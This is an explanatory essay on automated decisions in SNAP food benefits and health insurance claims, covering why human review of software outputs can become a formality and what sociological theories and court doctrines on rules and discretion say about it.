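# Automated decisions on benefits and insurance claims: when human review becomes a formality

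## How a claim is decided and what a human reviewer can do

Automated decision-making in benefits and insurance means using software to grant, refuse, flag or price claims. Welfare agencies use it to compare what applicants declare with other records and to renew or stop payments. Health insurers use it to approve treatment, pay bills and look for fraud. US state insurance regulators surveyed 93 companies in late 2024 and early 2025, and 84% reported using artificial intelligence (AI) or machine learning (NAIC, *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*).

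Agencies and insurers usually say that a person reviews the result. In human review, a person examines an automated output, before or after it takes effect, and has the power to change it. Reviewers exercise judgement when they read the case and would change the outcome if the evidence called for it. Clicking "approve" only because the workflow requires it is procedural compliance, though it can leave an identical record. How much a reviewer can do depends partly on the stage at which they review the case.

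### A claim for food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) is a US food benefit that states run under federal rules. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency in charge, estimates that states receive about 21.1 million initial applications a year. Applicants give details of each household member, including income, employment, shelter costs and resources. The state then verifies the information and interviews the applicant. According to the Food and Nutrition Service, federal law allows only public employees hired by the state under a merit system to conduct the interviews, determine eligibility and benefit levels, and make case changes that may affect either.

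States may also match applicants' information against outside data. A state that uses the income and eligibility verification system to do this must warn applicants that it will request data about them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the state may check a discrepancy with a "collateral contact", someone outside the household who can confirm the facts.

Suppose a match turns up wages the household did not report some months after approval. The automated output is only a mismatch. The wages may belong to someone else or to a job that has ended, so a caseworker who reviews the match has to check. If the state decides to cut the benefit, it must normally send a notice of adverse action at least 10 days before the cut takes effect. The Code of Federal Regulations (2025) requires the notice to include the proposed action and the reason for it, in easily understandable language, along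 with a telephone number and the right to a fair hearing. The household also learns from the notice that it can keep its current benefit while it waits for the hearing decision, and that it will owe the difference if it loses.

The hearing decision is due within 60 days of the request, or later if the household asks for a postponement. A state may also offer an informal conference, but under the hearing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), it cannot use the conference to delay or replace the hearing. A case can get human review twice, first when a worker checks the match and again before a hearing official, but the household must request the hearing.

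### A claim for medical care

A health insurance claim often begins before there is a bill, when the doctor asks the insurer for prior authorization, the approval required before the patient receives the care. As KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains, an insurer may also review care while the patient is receiving it (concurrent review) or afterwards, when it decides whether and how much to pay. Reviews of medical necessity at any of these stages are called utilization review.

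One insurer described to the NAIC how its vendor, Cohere, processes requests. Software turns a faxed request into structured data, splits the medical record into blocks of related text and extracts the clinical facts. The system then approves some requests because they pass a set of fixed rules. For others, a model uses earlier requests that clinicians had reviewed to estimate the probability that the care is medically necessary, and the system approves the request if the probability exceeds a threshold. The extracted text also goes to clinicians who review cases by hand. At many insurers, the final decision to refuse a request is made by a medical director, a physician whom the insurer employs or contracts to decide whether care is medically necessary.

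After a refusal, the patient can appeal to the insurer and then, under private coverage, to an external reviewer independent of the plan. While waiting, the patient is in a weaker position than the SNAP household, because someone refused prior authorization has no existing benefit to keep and must go without the care or find another way to pay for it.

Rules that require a clinician's involvement apply mostly to decisions about medical necessity. KFF notes that state laws on AI in utilization review do not necessarily cover administrative denials, such as a finding that the plan excludes the treatment. A patient may therefore receive a denial that no clinician reviewed or was required to review.

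### Where the person stands

Some arrangements involve no human at all. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) lists several among the states. In Illinois, a bot does the low-risk work of processing periodic reports in which a household declares no change, and it creates a task for a worker if a report is incomplete or shows a change. Texas has gone further and uses a bot to compare death records with the eligibility system. When the bot finds a perfect match for a one-person household, it updates the case, which triggers a notice of adverse action. If the match is wrong, the recipient may be the first person to check it.

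Insurers use full automation mainly to approve requests. Of 76 companies selling individual major medical policies, 52 told the NAIC that they were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior authorizations for approval, and 29 had it in production. For denials, nine were using, planning or exploring it, and four had it in production. Several companies forbid their vendors to automate denials. But these answers cover only AI, and companies can deny claims in bulk without it. KFF describes a US Department of Labor case against a large claims administrator that allegedly denied claims automatically, without judging whether each was medically necessary. The case ended in a settlement and a compensation fund.

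Next is sign-off, in which the software produces a finished decision and a person keeps or changes it. *Rethinking the Loop*, a guide to human oversight in public benefits (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), puts simple yes/no approval at one end of a range and more interactive uses at the other. Outsiders can't easily tell which one an organisation has. Insurers assured the NAIC that a human makes every denial, but that would be true whether a physician reads the record afresh or confirms a refusal already filled in on the screen.

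When software advises, a person makes the decision. The NAIC's staff distinguished two forms of advice. In "augmentation" a model suggests an answer, and in "support" it supplies information without suggesting one. They asked companies what share of their algorithms fell under each of these uses and under full automation. Of 84 companies, 54 reported no fully automated algorithms, 21 reported 5%, and two reported 75%. These figures don't show that few claims are decided automatically, because they count algorithms, and a single automated algorithm may handle more claims than all the others together. The survey's definition of AI also leaves out ordinary fixed rules.

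Software can also select cases for investigation without deciding any of them. Michigan's welfare department has begun to use an AI case reader that scans SNAP cases before payment and picks out likely errors. An official told state senators that staff could review only a relatively small number by hand, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The department says eligibility staff remain responsible for all case decisions. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Nevada and West Virginia have bought similar tools.

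Selection determines which cases nobody examines, even though it looks like the mildest of these arrangements because a person still decides each flagged case. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), the regulators' own summary of the NAIC survey, reports that 38 insurers in the individual market were using, planning or exploring AI to refer suspicious claims for investigation. The same table lists 29 with an interest in deciding non-fraudulent claims automatically. An insurer that does both sends some claims to an investigator and settles others with no person involved.

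### Rules, scores and language models

The type of software affects what a reviewer can check. Fixed rules are instructions that people write in advance, such as "renew if the report shows no change". The state bots in the federal memo follow such rules. The Food and Nutrition Service defines these bots by their "rule-based, non-discretionary logic". Fixed rules go wrong when a programmer mistranslates the law or the data are bad. A reviewer who knows the law can in principle find the faulty step, though Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point out that failures of automated rules spread more widely than a caseworker's mistakes and that their causes are harder to find.

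A statistical score, such as Cohere's probability of medical necessity or a fraud model's ranking of claims, is an estimate drawn from past cases. It has no single step that a reviewer could refute. Even if the probability is 0.9, this patient may be the one in ten for whom the treatment isn't necessary, so the reviewer has to go back to the patient's own record. Someone also chose the threshold for acting on the score, and an individual reviewer seldom has any say in that choice.

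Language models, which generate and summarise text, have so far been used mostly for tasks surrounding the decision. KFF reports that clinicians use generative AI to write up visits and draft material for prior authorization, and that patients and their doctors use it to write appeal letters. Insurers told the NAIC that they were exploring models to summarise clinical notes. Summaries are convenient, but a reviewer who reads only the summary cannot notice what it omits. The use of language models in welfare is less clear. Michigan's case reader uses Google's Vertex AI, but that platform hosts both generative and other machine-learning models, so we cannot tell from the product's name which type the state runs.

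A state only has to notify the federal Food and Nutrition Service of bots like those in the memo, but it must get approval before using AI. It must also explain how it will audit the AI tool's individual actions when someone appeals.

### What a reviewer needs

To review a decision, a person needs the evidence about the claimant, the software's output, and some account of what information the software used. A caseworker who sees a mismatch flag but not the two records behind it has no grounds for deciding whether to pass the flag on or drop it.

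Of the conditions for effective review, giving reviewers enough time conflicts most with the reason agencies and insurers buy the software, which is to handle more cases with the same staff. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban warn that proper oversight will probably offset some of that gain. One insurer told the NAIC that it may monitor how long staff take over decisions as a sign of automation bias, which means following an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Decision time is a crude measure because easy cases also go quickly, but a reviewer cannot read a long medical record in seconds.

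A competent reviewer has to know the subject, which is why Illinois reserves denials on medical necessity for a "clinical peer". The reviewer also has to know where the software tends to fail. Michele Gilman, a law professor who spoke to Michigan Advance about the state's case reader, said that reviewers without this knowledge may defer to the system too much. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban concede that nobody yet knows what training on the software's failures should look like.

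A reviewer can have less authority than their job title suggests. For example, an official who reviews an automated decision on someone's level of care may be free to overrule it and set a new level, or may only be able to change the level by a certain margin. In the second case, a person whom the software has placed far too low will stay too low, however carefully the official reads the file.

Last, the reviewer must be able to disagree without being worse off for it. Few employers punish disagreement openly, but they still discourage it if disagreeing requires a written justification while agreeing takes one click, or if managers reward speed. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, adds a motive that exists even without pressure from managers, which is that a person who follows the computer's advice can feel less responsible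 for the result.

Meeting one of these conditions does not make up for missing another. A physician who has full authority but no time to examine a claim is in much the same position as a clerk who has plenty of time but cannot change the decision.

### Counting changes and counting errors

Organisations often cite the number of decisions their reviewers change as evidence that the reviewers are paying attention. An override is a reviewer's decision that differs from the automated output, and the override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change. The correction rate is the share of *wrong* outputs that reviewers put right. A log of changes is enough to calculate the override rate, but calculating the correction rate also requires knowing which outputs were wrong.

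If an automated system produces 10,000 outputs, 800 of them wrong, and reviewers change 100, the override rate is 1%. At best, every change is right, which leaves 700 errors and gives a correction rate of 12.5% (100 out of 800). If only half the changes are right and the other half make correct outputs wrong, reviewers remove 50 errors and add 50, so the total is still 800. More generally, suppose there are *E* wrong outputs and *O* overrides, of which *C* correct an error and the rest make a correct output wrong. The number of errors after review is then *E* − *C* + (*O* − *C*), so review lowers the total only if more than half of the overrides are right.

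Now suppose that only 80 of the 10,000 outputs were wrong and reviewers again changed 100, so the override rate is still 1%. That rate could be adequate here, because the reviewers could have caught all 80 errors. Their other 20 changes would then have been to outputs that were not wrong, which does no harm if the law allowed more than one outcome but otherwise creates 20 new errors. The reviewers could also have missed all 80 errors and replaced 100 good decisions with wrong ones.

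| | 800 outputs wrong | 80 outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs changed, of 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Highest possible correction rate | 12.5% | 100% |
| Fewest original errors left standing | 700 | 0 |

An override rate therefore means little without an error rate, because a low override rate could reflect either accurate software or inattentive reviewers. When both rates are known, they do set a limit: the share of errors that reviewers correct cannot exceed the override rate divided by the error rate.

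To measure an error rate, someone has to independently recheck a sample of outputs, including those that reviewers left unchanged and, where software selects the cases, those it never flagged. Reversal rates, the share of appealed decisions that change on appeal, can't replace this check because they cover only people who appeal.

SNAP is unusual in having a published error rate, but the rate cannot show what software and staff each contributed to the errors, because it describes payments after both have finished. Blake gives the national figure as 10.62% for fiscal year 2025, counting overpayments and underpayments. Michigan Advance notes that the rate does not count wrongful denials. Yet one in three SNAP applicants is denied for failing to get through the process, not for being ineligible, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households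 in Need of SNAP Food Assistance*. Most states with an error rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay part of the benefits themselves, so they have a financial reason to reduce the errors that the rate counts, but much less reason to look for wrongful denials.

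## Sociological theories of why offices follow procedure over purpose

A state that works hardest on the errors that could cost it money is behaving much as sociologists would expect. For about a century, they have asked why officials with both a rule to follow and a purpose to serve so often lose sight of the purpose. Some blame officials' training and careers, while others blame the size of the caseload or the organisation's need to satisfy outsiders. Most of this work predates automated claims decisions, so any conclusions about human review are inferences from it.

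To compare the theories, suppose a caseworker must review 60 automated refusals in a working day of seven and a half hours. That leaves 7.5 minutes for each, although reading a file properly takes 25. The caseworker can agree with a refusal in one click but must write an explanation to change it.

### Impersonal rules and their advantages

Max Weber, a German sociologist, described bureaucracy as an "ideal type", a simplified model to compare real organisations against. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, describe its core as a disciplined hierarchy of professional public servants who follow rules, are hired on merit and treat people impersonally. Weber (1921), in *Bureaucracy*, also says that officials work from written files and that people can appeal a lower office's decision to a higher one. Such an office regulates matters by general rules rather than a separate command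 for each case. Weber contrasted this with patrimonial rule, under which a ruler hands out individual privileges and favours.

A caseworker who fitted the model would change every refusal in which the software had misapplied the rules, and no others, however sympathetic or irritating the claimant was. The caseworker would record the reason in the file. A colleague given the same 60 files would change the same refusals. The time spent on each file would depend on what the rules required the caseworker to check, and the model does not cover what happens when the day is too short to complete those checks.

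The case for such rules is clearest where officials worked without them. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officers at the Dutch State Student Grants Department once judged whether each scholarship applicant was gifted enough and poor enough, and then set the amount. They knew most of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

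A general rule based on family income would have prevented both decisions. Two students in the same position would have received the same grant, each could have worked out the amount before enrolling, and a prejudiced officer would have had less room to discriminate. Legal theorists defend general rules on similar grounds.

Rules can protect officials too. In *Economy and Society*, Weber (1922) describes how regular disciplinary procedures remove a superior's arbitrary power over subordinates. A manager who dislikes seeing refusals overturned will find it harder to punish a reviewer who can point to the rule that required the change.

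All of this depends on what the rule says. A rule that gave every girl a smaller grant would treat all girls alike but discriminate against them more consistently than the officers did. Claimants also differ in ways that rule-writers do not foresee. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) writes that frontline officials must balance equal treatment against responding to individual circumstances, and that there is no objective way to set the balance. He notes that governments adopt algorithms partly for their promise of consistency, but that many of those in use have had high error rates or been biased against women, minorities and people on low incomes.

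### When the rule becomes the aim

Weber concentrated on what bureaucracy achieves, while the American sociologist Robert K. Merton examined its problems in a 1940 essay, which he reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). He used the term "displacement of goals" for what happens when following a rule, at first a means to an end, becomes an end in itself.

Merton described the process in four steps. An effective bureaucracy needs officials to behave reliably, so it demands strict devotion to the rules. Officials then come to treat the rules as absolute and no longer connect them with a purpose. They therefore struggle to adapt to cases the rule-makers did not foresee. As a result, the habits that make the office efficient in general make it inefficient in particular cases. Merton compared this excess devotion to the margin of safety in a bridge, which an engineer builds stronger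 than the expected load requires.

His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot of Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen had declared in 1927 that he intended to become a US citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. The Department of Labor ruled that the Antarctic expedition had interrupted his residence, although he had travelled under the American flag and stayed at Little America, in a region that Americans had explored and claimed. The naturalisation bureau explained that it could not treat Little America as American soil without intruding on international questions outside its authority. This was a respectable reason, so the officials need not have been lazy or hostile to refuse him, even though his absence hardly suggested weak ties to the country.

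Career incentives reinforce the habit of putting procedure before purpose. The officials Merton described could expect lifelong employment, promotion by seniority and a pension, which reward discipline and make people timid about departing from regulations. He also thought officials seldom notice the problem, because they have come to value the rules beyond their usefulness.

On this account, our caseworker might be conscientious. Suppose the review procedure requires a check that each refusal carries a reason code, the right deadline and proof that the agency asked for missing documents. The caseworker spends the full 7.5 minutes on these checks, keeps flawless records and sincerely believes they have reviewed all 60 refusals. They override refusals where a code or document is missing, but rarely those that follow procedure perfectly and make no sense, such as when a claimant missed the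 deadline for a form because they were in hospital.

Merton supported the argument with illustrations and did not compare officials with different incentives. His explanation also fits some reviewers better than others. A physician who reviews claims for an insurer on a short contract may have no tenure, pension or seniority to protect, though the contract itself may give the physician a reason to be cautious.

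### When there are too many cases

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal directly with people and have wide discretion, the lawful freedom to choose between outcomes in a particular case. They are trained to respond to individuals, and many want to, but they have so many cases and so little time that they have to process people in bulk. Lipsky argued that the routines they develop to cope effectively become the policy that the public experiences.

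Lipsky also described goal displacement, but he traced it to workload. He cited Martin Levin's study of criminal courts, in which judges tended to treat getting through their caseloads as an end in itself. In Lipsky's account, an official may understand the purpose but be unable to serve it. Merton's explanation does not depend on workload, so it also covers officials who have plenty of time and still follow the form.

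Officials can save effort by letting someone else make the decision. Lipsky's examples were screening by junior staff, referral to another office, and "rubber-stamping", by which he meant accepting another person's judgement to avoid making one's own. An automated refusal gives the caseworker a finished judgement to rubber-stamp. Our caseworker would need 25 hours to read all 60 files properly. If they read only ten that look doubtful, that takes 250 minutes and leaves four minutes for each of the other 50. Overrides will therefore come mostly from files that looked doubtful at first glance, and the notes on the rest will be short or copied from one case to the next.

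Routine also limits what the caseworker can find. Lipsky described interviews at legal services offices in which lawyers interrupted their clients an average of 10.4 times in 35 minutes, while clients interrupted 3.8 times. The lawyers were fitting each new client to a familiar type of case. He argued that when offices ask only for the information their categories require, they find that clients fit those categories. Similarly, a reviewer who looks only at the fields the software used will tend to find that the refusal was correct.

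Performance measures add to the pressure. Good work is hard to measure in these jobs, so managers count what they can, and staff adjust their work to the count. Lipsky recalled Peter Blau's study of an employment agency where, once the agency was evaluated by its placement rate, counsellors focused on the people who were easiest to place. Housing inspectors could appear more productive by inspecting more premises and spending less time in each. A welfare office that counts completed reviews gives its caseworkers a reason to confirm refusals without reading the file, because every completed review counts the same.

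Hiring more staff might not stop offices from putting procedure over purpose. Lipsky thought that demand for public services tends to rise with supply, and that workers who finish early can expect more assignments. Workers therefore keep some spare time for bad days, which managers may mistake for idleness.

Overrides themselves can also be scarce, for example if managers tolerate only so many or if a scarce service has few places. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who can depart from a default rule *K* times in *T* decisions. The rule gives a place to the neediest household, but sometimes another household would benefit more. In each case the caseworker sees the possible gain, Δ, and either spends an override or saves it. The best policy is to override only if Δ is at least

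*V*(τ − 1, *k*) − *V*(τ − 1, *k* − 1),

where τ is the number of decisions left, including the present one, *k* is the number of overrides left, and *V* is the total benefit the caseworker can expect from that point on. The difference between the two terms is what an override would be worth if saved. With two decisions and one override left, it equals the average gain available in the last decision. If half of all cases offer no gain and the other half offer 10 on average, that value is 5, so the caseworker should let a gain of 4 pass and act on a gain of 6.

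A reviewer in this position can read a file, see that the default is worse than the alternative, and sensibly let the default stand. More time or training would not change that.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign households to emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. Overrides towards a service rose when recent departures had freed places in it. They were also more frequent on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, though the researchers acknowledge that staffing and intake schedules could explain this calendar pattern. The researchers also had to reconstruct the default rule from the assignment records, so an "override" in their data is a departure from the usual pattern, and the caseworker may not have seen a recommendation to reject. Still, the override rate varied with the supply of places,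 so it cannot simply measure how many defaults were wrong.

### Checks that satisfy outsiders

Merton and Lipsky explained the behaviour of individual officials, while the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan asked why organisations keep procedures that do little for the work. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), they distinguished an organisation's formal structure, its official plan of departments, posts and procedures, from what its staff do each day. They argued that organisations adopt many parts of the formal structure because the law, the professions or public opinion regard them as proper. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not they improve results.

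These general requirements often fit particular tasks badly. Enforcing them strictly would obstruct an organisation's work, and measuring the results would make the mismatch public. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations avoid both problems by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure, letting daily work vary, and avoiding inspections that would compare the two. In one of their examples, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates. Managers delegate to professionals and assume that they are doing their jobs. Outside bodies, such as accreditors and government agencies, also tend to accept credentials at face value.

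An agency that automates refusals must be able to tell courts and legislators that a person reviews them. Our caseworker's sign-off is enough by itself to meet that need. If Meyer and Rowan are right, the records will contain a name, a date and an outcome for each of the 60 refusals, but managers will not have collected data on how many refusals were wrong. Because nobody checks, the time the caseworker spends on a file will depend on conscience and colleagues.

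Meyer and Rowan's theory does not predict a low override rate, because decoupling leaves staff free to do the work badly or well. Meyer and Rowan stressed that displays of confidence are not fraudulent and can bring out people's best efforts. A conscientious caseworker might quietly correct many refusals, and managers would know the override rate but not the correction rate.

Green makes a related charge against lawmakers. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that the policies lend legitimacy to faulty tools without fixing them. He also concluded that they let agencies and vendors blame frontline staff for harm the staff were supposed to catch.

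Meyer and Rowan thought decoupling was most likely where outsiders find it hard to judge an organisation's output. This description fits insurers only partly. A health insurer knows exactly how much it pays out and has good reason to track it, but it can't find out whether a refusal was medically right without having another clinician read the record. It could therefore control its costs tightly and still have little idea how good its reviews are.

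In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power questioned whether outside audits are a remedy. He argued that auditors often check that an organisation has a system of checks without examining the underlying work. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to avoid inspection, but on Power's account audits can multiply without anyone looking at the decisions.

An auditor might sample 100 of a caseworker's reviews, find a completed sign-off on each and report full compliance, even if ten of the refusals the caseworker approved were wrong. Under such an audit, an override with a missing signature will cause more trouble than a wrong refusal with a complete record, so staff have reason to spend their time on the form. Their notes become longer and more alike as they learn what the auditor looks for.

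### Telling the explanations apart

Each of these mechanisms can produce a complete set of sign-offs and few overrides, so the agency cannot tell from those figures alone which one is at work. It would learn more by changing one condition at a time, for example by cutting the queue from 60 refusals a day to 18, which would allow 25 minutes for each. If workload was the cause, the caseworker should then read more of each file and correct more errors, whereas a caseworker who had come to treat the procedure as the purpose would spend the extra time checking codes and deadlines more carefully.

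Another test would be to propose that independent experts recheck a sample of refusals. Lipsky expected frontline staff to resist having their performance measured, because it limits their independence. Meyer and Rowan expected managers to resist too, and outside bodies not to insist. If an agency readily paid for such rechecks and published the results, that would count against the decoupling explanation, at least for that agency. The causes can also combine. For example, managers who never measure errors have no evidence to support a request for a smaller caseload.

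### From caseworkers to system designers

All these accounts assume that an official makes the decision, or at least could make it. Bovens and Zouridis asked what happens to officials' discretion when a computer takes over their work, and followed the Dutch student grants agency as it made that change.

The agency began to mechanise in the mid-1960s. At first computers stored information and printed the officers' decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it. A printed template required fixed categories of decision, which determined what information the officers should collect. By the early 1980s the computer proposed decisions using fixed rules, without machine learning, and the officers could do little more than accept or reject them. The law still made the officers responsible for assessing applications, but in practice their review had become a formality in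 which they "merely pressed a button".

A new law in 1986 set out the assessment in detail and removed even that step. Clerks typed in the forms, and the computer decided and printed the result. A person assessed the application only if the student lodged an objection. After a reorganisation that began around 1996, applicants increasingly entered their own data, and the clerks' jobs began to disappear too.

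Bovens and Zouridis generalised this history into three kinds of organisation.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computers | Supportive | Leading | Decisive |
| Human involvement in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Central staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion for officials who apply the law | Ample | Little | None |

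The handling of Dutch traffic fines changed faster. Before 1990, a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could give a warning, and a prosecutor or judge might later consider the circumstances. Under the new system, a camera recorded the number plate, police staff entered the data, and a central agency sent the fine without anyone judging the case. Officials reviewed the case only if the driver appealed. Prosecutors had been able to reduce a fine if a road sign was missing, but the new law did not allow this.

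People still made choices, but at an earlier stage, when designers, lawyers and computer specialists had to decide how to define vague terms in the law and turn them into decision trees. In the student grants system, they built in an interpretation of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. A designer's misreading affects everyone to whom the rule applies, rather than only the people on one caseworker's caseload. Bovens and Zouridis therefore regarded the design of these systems as a kind of lawmaking that parliament ought to supervise.

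They saw merit in full automation, since an expert system "will not look out the window" to see whether a student came by car. But they also saw a new kind of arbitrariness in systems too rigid to take account of facts that ought to matter. Their proposals included hardship clauses that would let people point out circumstances the algorithm did not cover, a guarantee that a staff member would assess an individual's situation on request, and public access to the decision trees.

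Sign-off on automated benefit and insurance decisions belongs to the middle stage, screen-level bureaucracy, which may be the worst of the three. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson (2000), who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where an expert system supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete, because civil servants relied on it too heavily. In a footnote, Bovens and Zouridis concede that the screen-level bureaucracy may be only "the third-best option".

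Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to large agencies that process formal, routine cases. Laws with an if/then structure convert into code more easily than laws that require an official to weigh several interests. By that reasoning, full automation suits a benefit's income limit better than an insurer's judgement of medical necessity.

### Whether technology removes discretion

Later scholars, among them Aurélien Buffat, Peter André Busch and Helle Zinner Henriksen, and Tony Evans, have argued that technology can also preserve or create discretion, since software works from the data people enter. Suppose a benefit has an income limit of 2,000 a month and a claimant earned 1,600, 1,700 and 2,400 in the last three months. If the rules let the caseworker enter either the latest month or the average, entering the latest month leads to a refusal, and entering the average of 1,900 leads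 to an approval. Either way, the caseworker has decided the case without an override appearing in the log. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found something similar among Polish employment clerks, who were reluctant to overrule a profiling algorithm but had unofficial ways of working around it.

If this is common, a low override rate may also mean that reviewers or their colleagues have already steered the software towards the result they wanted. This hidden discretion can help claimants whom the rules fit badly, but it can also bring back the prejudices that the rules were meant to exclude.

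Part of the disagreement is about what "discretion" means. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, found that the concept has many facets and that lawyers and social scientists approach it differently. Bovens and Zouridis mostly traced the freedom that the law and official procedure gave to staff. Someone who studies office behaviour may count any influence a clerk has on the result as discretion, whether or not it is permitted. Even when the law leaves clerks no choice, how they handle the data can still affect who gets paid.

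Override logs cannot show whether discretion has passed from caseworkers to the system's designers. It would help to study an office that assigns similar claims to caseworkers at random, and to compare the caseworkers' approval rates before and after automation. If discretion has passed to the designers, differences between caseworkers should nearly disappear, and approvals should change abruptly when someone rewrites the code. If caseworkers have kept their discretion, claimants' chances will still depend on who handles the file, and the differences should be visible in the data that each caseworker enters. An unusual number of incomes just below the limit would suggest that caseworkers are using discretion, but claimants could also cause this by adjusting what they earn or report, so researchers would have to watch the caseworkers to be sure.

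The Dutch cases cannot test this. For traffic fines, a new law and a new information system arrived together in 1990, so their effects are hard to separate. For student grants, the officers had lost most of their leeway by the early 1980s, so the 1986 law cannot have been the cause. But growth in the number of applicants had also pushed the agency to standardise its assessments, so the computers were not the only influence. A better comparison would follow offices that install the same software at different dates while the law and the caseload stay the same.

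## Legal theories of general rules and individual judgement

If a claimant's chances depend on which caseworker handles the claim, one legal question is whether the law gave the caseworker a choice. In legal theory, the balance Green described between equal treatment and individual circumstances is partly a choice between rules and standards. A rule, such as an income limit of 2,000 a month, fixes in advance which facts count and what follows from them, while a standard, such as "fair and reasonable", leaves more of those decisions to the official.

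Even when a rule is precise, a person has to establish the facts, check that the rule covers them and, where the law allows exceptions, consider whether to make one. Courts developed duties for each of these tasks long before agencies used AI.

### A hearing before benefits stop

In the late 1960s, New York City residents sued welfare officials who had stopped their payments, or were about to, without notice or a hearing. The city then adopted a procedure with several stages of human review. A caseworker who doubted someone's eligibility had to discuss it with them before recommending that payments stop. If a supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter giving reasons and had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the record. The recipient could submit a written statement for this review but could not appear in person, and could get a full hearing only after payments had stopped.

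In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that cutting off welfare before giving the recipient a hearing violated the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take a person's property without fair procedure. The justices regarded welfare as an entitlement, closer to property than to charity. They stressed that someone wrongly cut off would have nothing to live on while waiting for a hearing, and would be too busy finding food to fight the decision.

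Three officials might examine a case before payments stopped, but the recipient never spoke to the one who made the final decision. Many recipients could not write well enough to argue on paper, and a written statement cannot be adapted to the official's concerns as they emerge. The Court also thought it unsafe to rely on caseworkers to present the recipient's side, because they had usually gathered the evidence against the recipient.

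The justices therefore required a hearing at which recipients could give evidence orally, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer, though the state did not have to pay for one. The official had to base the ruling on evidence from the hearing and give reasons, and could not have taken part in the decision under review. A reviewer who confirms an automated refusal on screen, without hearing from the claimant, does not provide such a hearing.

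Justice Hugo Black dissented in *Goldberg*, objecting that the state would have to keep paying people its officials believed ineligible, with little prospect of getting the money back. He also predicted that agencies would investigate applicants for longer before granting them benefits. *Goldberg* did not protect applicants from this delay, because it concerned people already receiving welfare. The Due Process Clause also does not ordinarily bind private insurers.

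In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court limited *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) by allowing the government to stop disability benefits after a paper review, with a hearing later. Judges now weigh the claimant's interest against the government's, including cost, and consider the risk of error and how much extra safeguards would probably help.

### Policies that guide and policies that bind

Courts in England, Australia and elsewhere apply a common-law doctrine on whether an official is exercising judgement at all. When a statute gives officials discretion, they may adopt a policy on how to use it, but they may not refuse to consider departing from the policy. Lawyers call such a refusal "fettering" discretion.

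The leading English case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971). The Board of Trade could make grants towards industrial equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each, so it received no grant for them. The House of Lords found for the ministry. Lord Reid accepted that an authority with many similar applications might develop a policy precise enough to call a rule, as long as it would still listen to "anyone with something new to say".

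By this reasoning, an agency with discretion could normally follow a score when deciding claims. It would act unlawfully if the software gave staff no way to depart from the score, or if staff never considered doing so. Claimants would find it hard to prove that staff never considered it, because a low override rate would not be enough evidence. Officials can also paste a sentence into each refusal saying they considered the individual circumstances.

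The doctrine does not apply where the law leaves officials no discretion. If parliament itself fixes an income limit, an official who applies it without exception is doing what the law requires. Lawmakers can therefore openly remove individual judgement from part of a decision, as happened in US disability law in 1978.

### The disability grid

US disability benefits are for people whose impairments prevent them from doing their past work or any other substantial work that exists in the national economy. Such work counts even if there is no vacancy nearby or no one would hire the claimant. Until 1978, officials usually relied on vocational experts, who testified at hearings about the jobs a claimant could do. Critics found that these experts treated similar claimants differently. The government replaced much of their testimony with the medical-vocational guidelines, which lawyers call "the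 grid".

An official uses the grid when a claimant cannot return to past work and has a severe impairment that does not qualify automatically. The official first decides the claimant's "residual functional capacity", the most physically demanding work the person can still sustain. This determines which table applies, for example the one for sedentary work or the one for light work. The official can then find the row for the claimant's age, education and work experience without a computer, and that row gives the decision, "disabled" or "not disabled".

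Carmen Campbell, a 52-year-old hotel maid with a back condition, applied for disability benefits in 1979. An administrative law judge, the official who hears disability appeals, found that she could no longer work as a maid but could do light work. She had a limited education and had done only unskilled jobs. These findings put her under Rule 202.10, so he found her not disabled. The table below shows what happens under the current rules in the Social Security Administration's *Appendix 2 to Subpart P of Part 404* if one of his findings changes and the rest stay the same.

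| Finding changed | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None: light work, age 50–54, limited education, unskilled | 202.10 | Not disabled |
| Sedentary work instead of light | 201.09 | Disabled |
| Age 55 or over | 202.01 | Disabled |
| Illiterate | 202.09 | Disabled |

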